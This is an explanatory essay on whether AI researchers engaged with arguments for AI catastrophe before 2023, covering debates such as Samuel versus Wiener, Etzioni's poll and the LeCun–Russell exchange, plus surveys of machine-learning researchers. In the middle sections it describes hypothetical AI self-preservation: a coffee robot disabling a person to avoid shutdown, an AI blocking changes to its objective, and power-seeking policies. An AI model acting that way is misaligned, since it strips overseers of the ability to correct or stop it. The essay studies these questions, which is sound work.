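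Rutherford was right if he meant only that bombarding atoms could not become a useful source of power, which he had examined, but wrong if he meant that nobody would ever get useful power from atoms. He could not have examined a process that was still unknown. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the possibility more seriously and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it. His public remark may be a poor guide to what he believed. Most lists of bad predictions quote only the word "moonshine", so readers can't tell which claim he had dismissed.

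### Why these cases give no error rate

The table doesn't show that unexamined dismissals are usually wrong. People rarely remember that an expert rejected something unless it later succeeded, because the success makes the story surprising.

Suppose scientists in one field dismissed 1,000 claims without examining them, and only 10 of the claims were true. If writers remembered eight of those mistakes and two of the correct dismissals, their readers would find an error rate of 80%, when the real rate was 1%. The same ten stories could come from a field that was wrong 200 times in 1,000, if its mistakes were less memorable. Readers can't tell which kind of field produced the stories, so they can't use the stories to estimate how likely AI researchers who dismiss catastrophe are to be wrong.

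Hindsight also affects how people classify the cases. Once they know that an expert was wrong, they look for signs of carelessness and tend to find them. They remember Woolley's complaint about the cost of space travel as a denial of physics, and a chemical analysis as a refusal to examine the evidence. The winners of a dispute may also have reasons to tell it this way. Dieks argues that the story that von Neumann made a foolish mistake helped Bell and others discredit the established interpretation of quantum mechanics.

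The record also can't include errors that caused human extinction. If the Los Alamos physicists had been wrong to conclude that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record the mistake. Humanity's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how well scientists judge such risks, and the quality of the physicists' calculation is better evidence.

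To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to choose the claims before knowing how those claims turned out. They could take every claim submitted to an academy in one year, judge from the records how carefully its members examined each one, and only then check which were true. The resulting rate would apply only to that mixture of claims. An academy that received mostly circle-squaring papers could reject everything and have an excellent record. Researchers would also have to leave out some disputed claims, including cryonics, because nobody yet knows whether the critics are right.

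### Where the mistakes came from

These cases can't tell us how often experts are wrong, but they do show how competent people can make mistakes. Several of the scientists had correctly answered a narrower question than the one at issue. Bickerton's figures were roughly right for a projectile that keeps its explosive on board, Rutherford was right about the experiments he knew, and Wegener's critics were right to reject the forces he proposed, but none of these points ruled out the broader claims. It is therefore worth checking whether the reason for a dismissal applies to the strongest version of a claim or only to one way it might be true.

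Other mistakes spread because people trusted a result they had not checked. Bohr's supporters at the Danish seminar could have asked which assumptions the proof needed, and health officials could have asked where the 5-micron figure came from. Asking these questions takes much less time than redoing the research.

Gaps between fields made such checks less likely. Doctors knew about infection, while engineers and physicists knew how particles move through air. Chemists studied the stones and physicists the fireballs. In each case, the people who needed the other field's knowledge didn't know about it or didn't think it was relevant.

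Correct dismissals often have the same weaknesses. Most people who correctly reject a new method of squaring the circle have never read the 1882 proof that it is impossible.

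## Did AI researchers who dismissed catastrophe before 2023 answer the arguments?

Some researchers answered the arguments, but most of the best-known dismissals did not. AI researchers published little on the subject before 2014, and those who mentioned it often said only that powerful AI was a long way off, which is compatible with the five-step argument. Better replies appeared from 2014 on. The fullest exchange took place in 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post.

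### Samuel against Wiener

In late 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave a talk on automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version published in Science, argues that machines that learn can go beyond what their designers foresaw and may act too fast for people to intervene. People should therefore be quite sure that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". A newspaper report of the talk, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, was headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", though Wiener's worry was not that machines would be evil. His argument covers the third step of the argument for catastrophe, misalignment, and part of the fifth,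 the failure to stop it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Few people were better qualified, since he had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

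Samuel named a premise, that machines could have goals of their own, and gave a reason for denying it. But Wiener's warning applied even to a machine with no will of its own, if people gave it the wrong purpose and it carried that purpose out. Samuel also repeated a claim Wiener had already rejected, that nothing can come out of a machine that wasn't put into it. With his phrase about subsidiary intentions, Samuel even conceded something to the other side, because the fourth step, instrumental convergence, is about subgoals that a system derives from the goal it was given.

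Samuel didn't change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown it to be largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. They had done good, but no computer in 1981 was remotely as capable as the first step supposes, so two decades of safe use are little evidence about the later steps. In the same comments, Samuel criticised Wiener for assuming in 1952, when Wiener was less worried, that what was difficult for computers was impossible.

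### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them prominent AI researchers. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, says they split into three groups, which covered near-term concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. They then met for three days at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

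The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures is the best evidence that leading AI researchers had discussed loss of control before the subject became famous. Its report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also favoured more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems.

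However, the interim report gives the panel's conclusion without its reasoning. A reader can't tell whether members thought that machines would never become capable enough, or that engineers would keep control of very capable ones. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, co-chair Bart Selman recalls a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside AI, and members found them too alarmist. Five years later, Selman says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. If that is right, much of the earlier comfort depended on the belief that powerful AI was far away. Better computer vision is a reason to expect capable machines sooner, but it isn't evidence about whether people could control them.

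### "Overpopulation on Mars"

After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, journalists began asking AI researchers what they thought of it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied that November in an essay called *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*. He thought it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that people had mistaken real advances in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with feelings and a will of its own, which was enormously harder. This is a reason to doubt the first two steps of the argument for a long time to come, but the argument doesn't involve malevolence or feelings.

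The most quoted remark of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as also saying that most people he talked to didn't think the field was on the path to sentience.

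Both men repeated objections that already had published answers. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted work to begin early because they thought the problem would take several decades to solve. They also said the danger was a machine that destroys people as a side effect of doing something else, not one that suddenly "wakes up" and hates them. Brooks wrote a month before that article, but Bostrom's book had already made both points.

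Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), adapted from *Human Compatible*. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but many laboratories are trying to build human-level AI. He compared this effort to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Ng's remark fails most of the engagement checklist, but the checklist is a harsh test for one sentence from a talk. Ng was explaining how he chose to spend his time, and someone can believe a danger is real without working on it. He had also served on the 2009 panel, so he had probably heard much more about the question than his joke suggests. A short dismissal doesn't show whether its author had examined the argument.

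Readers can expect fuller arguments from an official report. In 2014 Horvitz helped to found the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University as a successor to the 2009 study. Its first report, in September 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. It also said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. The claim about an imminent threat is modest and had some support, but the report gives no reasons for the claim about superhuman robots, which denies the first step in the argument for catastrophe. Russell compared that claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

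The AI100 panel's task was to describe life in a typical city in 2030, which explains why it spent so little space on the subject. Its chair, Peter Stone, had also been on the 2009 panel, so these two official statements were not fully independent.

### Etzioni's poll

The sharpest public dispute of these years was about what AI researchers believed. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. According to the subheading, few of "the people who should really know" saw a threat.

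Etzioni's evidence was a poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent it on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, who are recognized for sustained contributions to the field. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

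| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces several of them. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries. Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

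In November Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about danger. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have given a similar date, and had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that if a danger more than 25 years away didn't count, nobody should have worried about climate change either.

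They were right about the poll. Only the 20 Fellows who said "never" gave an answer that rules out catastrophe, because it denies the first step. The other 60 accepted that step and said nothing about the rest. Some may have thought the danger negligible and others may have agreed with Russell, but the poll doesn't show how many.

Dafoe and Russell's own evidence about expert opinion was thin too. They cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom of the 100 most cited AI authors, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, and only 29 of the 100 replied, according to the computer scientist Toby Walsh in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Walsh also judged Etzioni's question too ambiguous, and its four answers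 too coarse, to support many conclusions. The Fellows who answered Etzioni's question included well-known figures such as Brooks, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig.

Etzioni replied on the same page as Dafoe and Russell. He apologised for printing the comparison with Donald Trump, as he had already done privately to Bostrom. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that people should avoid personal attacks and assess the risk with data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't explain how a question about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger.

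Etzioni had still given the problem some thought. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper on how to stop software agents from causing harm while they carry out instructions, and he was another member of the 2009 panel. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years. He objected that the matter wasn't urgent, and he had some evidence. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and no entrant had scored more than 60% on the multiple-choice part.

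Etzioni later said what would change his mind, which few other doubters had done. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists the warning signs he proposed in 2020, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. All of them concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, so they test only the first step.

### Davis reviews Bostrom

Ernest Davis of New York University, an expert on common sense in AI, was one of the few researchers who reviewed Bostrom's book at length. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), published in the journal Artificial Intelligence the following year, praised the chapters on how superintelligence might come about but attacked those on its dangers.

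Davis disputed the idea that a great increase in intelligence brings a great increase in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans mastery over other animals. Davis replied that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without giving any animal such power. He suggested that a superintelligence might have no more mastery over us than an elephant has over a mouse. He also gave little weight to the speed of computers, because a slow machine can do whatever a fast one does if people are willing to wait.

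Davis also denied that it would be especially hard to make an AI behave ethically. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand what they think is right, and he couldn't see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow those standards. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine couldn't manipulate their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. As a further precaution, he suggested that engineers hide a device inside a robot, out of its reach, to cut its power on a signal.

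Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen, but complained that it exaggerated Bostrom's claims. He wrote that Bostrom had not said that intelligence could be infinite or that it made a machine omnipotent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, writing in *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book.

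Bensinger argued that saving time matters a great deal, because scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. He conceded that they might still have to wait for slow things such as building a particle accelerator. On ethics, he answered that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He added that asking the machine to solve the problem wouldn't help unless people could already tell whether its answer was honest.

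Davis returned to these points in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He still thought Bostrom and others believed that "if you're smart enough you get to be God", and he countered that a genius from 2019 who arrived in a Neolithic village could be killed like anyone else. He also argued that machines didn't need a perfect theory of ethics, only enough understanding to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil" acts. An AI with common sense, in his view, would know not to commit mass murder to fetch milk. He put the chance that autonomous AI would become one of our major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred.

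The interviewer then mentioned Bensinger's argument that a modern person sent back in time could gain a lot of power. Davis said he had missed or forgotten it, though the interviewer had left out the important part, that the traveller could take modern technology along. Davis also said he hadn't followed the new AI safety teams' work very closely. He had clearly examined the argument and had reasons for rejecting parts of it, but he hadn't dealt with the difference between understanding morality and being moved by it.

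Davis was less dismissive than a summary of his conclusions suggests. He accepted that something could always go wrong with a very intelligent machine. He also had no objection in principle to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, which is more than many people worried about AI catastrophe were asking for.

### Would intelligence explode?

Two other detailed replies addressed I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating rate. Toby Walsh gave six arguments against it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). One is that speed is different from intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Another is that returns may diminish. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first improvement. Roman Yampolskiy,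 a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responded to all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and thought an explosion was more likely than Walsh did.

Walsh described the idea accurately and gave clear reasons for doubting it. But he expected machines to exceed human intelligence within a few decades even without an explosion, so he accepted the first of the five steps. Slower growth would make the fifth step less likely, because people would have more time to notice and correct problems, but it wouldn't affect the steps about goals.

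François Chollet, a Google engineer known for the programming library Keras, went further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that no mind is intelligent in isolation, because what people can do depends on their bodies, their surroundings and above all their civilisation. He added that people with very high IQs don't usually have a correspondingly large effect on the world. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. But Chollet thought it advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists and their spending grow exponentially, because each discovery is harder than the last.

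Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied at length the next month. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have brains of the same general design and live on the same planet, but have affected it very differently. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which had just surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for a few days. Chollet's argument is stronger in fields where progress depends on slow experiments than in games that a computer can play against itself. The two therefore disagreed about whether most real problems are more like those fields or those games, and evidence could help answer that question.

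### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

In a longer 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Rodney Brooks this time included misaligned values among the fears he discussed. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that the program might understand this and still have no reason to stop, if its objective gives no weight to people's problems.

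Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, defended a more developed version of the same objection. In a New York Times article in October 2019, she discussed Russell's example of a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and concludes it should get rid of people. She found it implausible that anything could be superintelligent yet lack the common sense to understand what its instructions meant. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) supports this by arguing against Bostrom and Russell's view that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It argues that intelligence in humans seems to be bound up with emotions, bodies and culture, and that nothing in psychology shows it could be separated from them.

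Mitchell worked from the defenders' own version of the argument, named the assumption she rejected, and drew on a relevant science. Her objection is better than the claim that a machine would know what people want, because it addresses why a machine that knew this might also care about it. But humans are only one kind of intelligence, and even among them the connection between knowing and caring is weak, as with a successful fraudster who understands very well what the victims want.

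### The coffee robot

In September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and helped invent modern neural networks. They argued that people connect intelligence with dominance because of their own history as violent primates, but that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". In their view, AI will have only the goals people set for it, because it never went through the evolution that gave animals an instinct to survive.

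The article doesn't mention instrumental convergence, the standard answer to this point, though Stephen Omohundro had published it 11 years earlier. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, commenter Elliot Olds raised it at once and said he had never seen LeCun address it. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, joined in. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, both sides change what they are arguing about.

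Russell began with a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch the robot off with probability p before it finishes, then the robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button whenever p is above zero, even though it has no hatred, fear or instinct for survival.

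Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or have robots of their own to protect them. If an attack fails with probability q, pressing the button is worth 1 − q, and the robot presses it only when q is smaller than p. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If they subtract a penalty c for harming anyone, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, and a penalty of 1 or more always prevents it. Both replies are correct, but Russell was also correct, because he had described a robot with no safeguards and no one to fear. His example shows that dangerous behaviour doesn't need a survival instinct, but not that real machines will behave dangerously.

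The argument then moved from the fourth step to the third, whether designers can put enough safeguards into a machine's objective. Russell thought they couldn't foresee everything a very capable machine might do. He gave the example of Facebook, whose systems had maximised clicks, with bad effects that led the company to change the objective. LeCun found this reassuring, because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. He said societies had used laws to correct people and corporations for thousands of years, and machines would be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly.

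Bengio asked what would happen if an AI could block attempts to change its objective. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI to set the objectives, and specialised machines to defeat any that went wrong. Bengio replied that a network used to judge another tends to be biased, and that training against a fixed judge doesn't work. He also worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time for correction. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk.

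By the end, LeCun said he thought everyone accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objective and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change, a risk he considered very low. He also said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

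This is a considered disagreement. LeCun stated the argument correctly, accepted part of it, and explained why he rejected the rest. Neither side persuaded the other, and the tone was sometimes poor, with Russell comparing Zador's objection to a denial that 2 + 2 = 4. Alexander Turner and colleagues later studied the mathematical part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in many simple environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. Their theorems describe ideal strategies and don't establish whether training produces systems that follow them.

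### Denial, or reasonable neglect?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell attributes this record to denial in the field. Some AI researchers had told him that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and others that people can always switch a machine off. To those who said it was too soon to worry, he answered that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem. Russell thought such able people would never accept reasoning this weak on another subject, and that they were defending their field against an attack.

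Some testimony from inside the field supports him. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher recalls hearing the arguments about power-seeking and shutdown before 2012 and assuming that experts must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Earlier periods of hype had ended in disappointment, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. If many newcomers made the same assumption, researchers were confident partly because they deferred to colleagues who had not examined the question either.

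Russell collected his examples to criticise them, though, and some were casual remarks, so his list can't show how many researchers had better replies. Explaining opponents' views by their psychology is also risky, because it can replace an answer to what they said. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for what causes the doubts, and proposes ways to reduce them. That approach makes sense only if the doubts are mistaken, which is the point in dispute.

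The other explanation is that researchers had more useful work to do. Before 2012 AI systems could hardly recognise a cat in a photograph, and nobody knew what a generally intelligent machine would be like. In his 2017 essay Brooks compared predictions about it to claims about magic. If people can give an imagined technology any power they like, no argument about its limits can refute them. A researcher could reasonably read Bostrom's book, decide that nobody could test its claims yet, and return to their own research.

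Russell replied to LeCun that the argument did not require a design for a future machine, because it applied to anything that gets better at pursuing a fixed objective. That is a fair answer about the logic, but it is less convincing about research priorities, since safety work on an unknown kind of system may be useless. LeCun pointed out that the systems of 2019 mostly learned in advance and then carried out a task without pursuing any objective as they ran.

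The second explanation therefore justifies a good deal of silence, and remarks such as Ng's about how to spend one's time, but not confident public statements that there is no danger. Someone who thinks a question is too speculative to study should say that nobody knows the answer. But the 2009 panel proposed reassuring the public, AI100 called superhuman robots probably impossible, and Etzioni's headline described what experts thought of a threat they hadn't been asked about. AI has since advanced much faster than most of these critics expected, but getting the timing wrong doesn't show that they hadn't thought about control.

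### The count

The table applies the engagement checklist to twelve items. "Partly" in the last column usually means that someone on the other side replied and little discussion followed.

| Critic | Step disputed | States the argument fairly | Names a premise | Gives a reason | Answers the best known reply | Others take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel, 1960 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
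| AAAI panel, 2009 | Unclear | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Brooks, 2014 | 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Davis, 2014 | 1, 3, 5 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Ng, 2015 | None (timing) | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Walsh, 2016 | 5, indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI100, 2016 | 1, 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Etzioni, 2016 | None (timing) | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
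| Brooks, 2017 | 1, 3 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Chollet, 2017 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitchell, 2019 and 2021 | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Clear passes** | | **4** | **9** | **8** | **1** | **2** |

Several of these marks are debatable. LeCun and Zador's row includes the Facebook discussion, and their article alone would fail the first and fourth questions. Walsh and Chollet pass the first question for their accounts of the intelligence explosion, but an intelligence explosion is only one way to reach the first step. A stricter judge might also fail Davis on the first question, as Bensinger would.

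Most of the critics had a reason for rejecting a particular premise, so AI researchers had offered more than ridicule. They did much worse at answering replies already in print. Only LeCun and Zador addressed instrumental convergence directly, and they did so after a commenter asked them to.

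## What did surveys of machine-learning researchers find from 2016 to 2023?

In anonymous surveys from 2016 to 2023, the typical machine-learning researcher usually gave AI catastrophe a probability of about 5%. This suggests that the field had not dismissed the risk, though Etzioni's headline or Ng's remark about Mars could easily have given that impression. The surveys also reached thousands of researchers, few of whom had ever argued about the subject in print. But respondents could give a probability without having examined the question, and some of their other answers suggest that many did.

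### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the largest series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), since 2016. Her team surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, in which 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. The second round, in 2022, had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, in October 2023, when the team expanded from two venues to six and wrote to about 20,000 people. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

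The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Each person answered a random selection of the questions. The team also varied the wording of the same question between people to see how much it affected the answers.

Many questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, respondents assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the team added questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the median answers.

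| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | – | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | 5% |

Respondents varied widely around these medians. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question, and about one in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 25% chance. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

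The team also showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous. The summary contains the third and fourth steps of the five-step argument, misalignment and instrumental convergence. In 2016, 70% said that the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the first figure had risen to 86% and the second had fallen to 30%.

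These answers are more informative than the probabilities, because respondents had just read a version of the argument. They also help explain why the public picture was wrong. Ng was talking about what to work on, and Etzioni asked only for a date in his poll. Most 2016 ESPAI respondents could have agreed with both men about priorities and timing while accepting that Russell had identified a real problem.

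However, when the team asked 671 respondents in 2023 how far concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can think most popular fears are confused and still give catastrophe a probability of 5%, so those who gave that figure didn't necessarily sympathise with people who worry about AI, such as Bostrom or Russell.

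### Other surveys and interviews

A separate survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), asked a similar question between the first two rounds of ESPAI and found a lower median probability, 2%, of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The survey ran mostly in late 2019 among authors from the same two conferences, and about 20% responded. Most respondents were given a slightly less demanding definition of machine intelligence, which required machines to outperform the typical worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, but it isn't clear that this would make catastrophe seem less likely. The lower median may reflect a real difference between the samples, or it may be due to chance.

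Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, ran their own survey in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked respondents to agree or disagree with statements instead of giving probabilities. Of those respondents, 58% thought artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for researchers in their field, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

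The second result is hard to interpret. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war, while others objected to talk of AI making decisions at all. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum summary of the results, adds that some people had in mind systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and launch weapons, which needn't involve an AI with goals of its own. The sample was also small, at 327 people, or about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

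Respondents to the NLP survey also predicted what their colleagues would say. On average, they expected 47% to agree that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They did know that their field was split over artificial general intelligence. Specialists can therefore be badly wrong about their colleagues' opinions, and anyone who defers to colleagues may be deferring to a view that few of them hold.

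Interviews can show how people respond to an argument when someone puts it to them, which surveys usually can't. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers and took them through the arguments about misaligned objectives and instrumental subgoals. The interviewees were divided over both. One would expect less division if the field had already examined and refuted the arguments, though people who agree to an hour of conversation may be more open to the subject than their colleagues.

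### Signs of unexamined answers

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 one group of ESPAI respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. In all three rounds the two dates were more than 60 years apart, though they should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

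Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The group that forecast occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the group that forecast tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If a few minutes of thinking about particular jobs can push a forecast back by decades, the people who forecast tasks had probably not thought about those jobs.

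A smaller change to the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents stated the probability that machines would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. The rest stated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These are two ways of describing the same forecast, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 2019. As with the moral philosophers, such an effect is better evidence of how far to trust the answers than of whether people had thought about the question.

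The catastrophe medians look much steadier, since the 2023 median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the fourth. But if most respondents choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, many of them can change their answers without moving the median from 5%. Something like this happened between 2022 and 2023, when the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed the same.

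Only one wording changed the median, and it did so in the wrong direction. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to AI advances causing extinction, but 10% to extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The first event includes the second, so the second can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the words "human inability to control" brought to mind a scenario that people answering the broader question hadn't thought of. On the timing questions in 2023, however, 196 respondents did contradict themselves by giving an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one.

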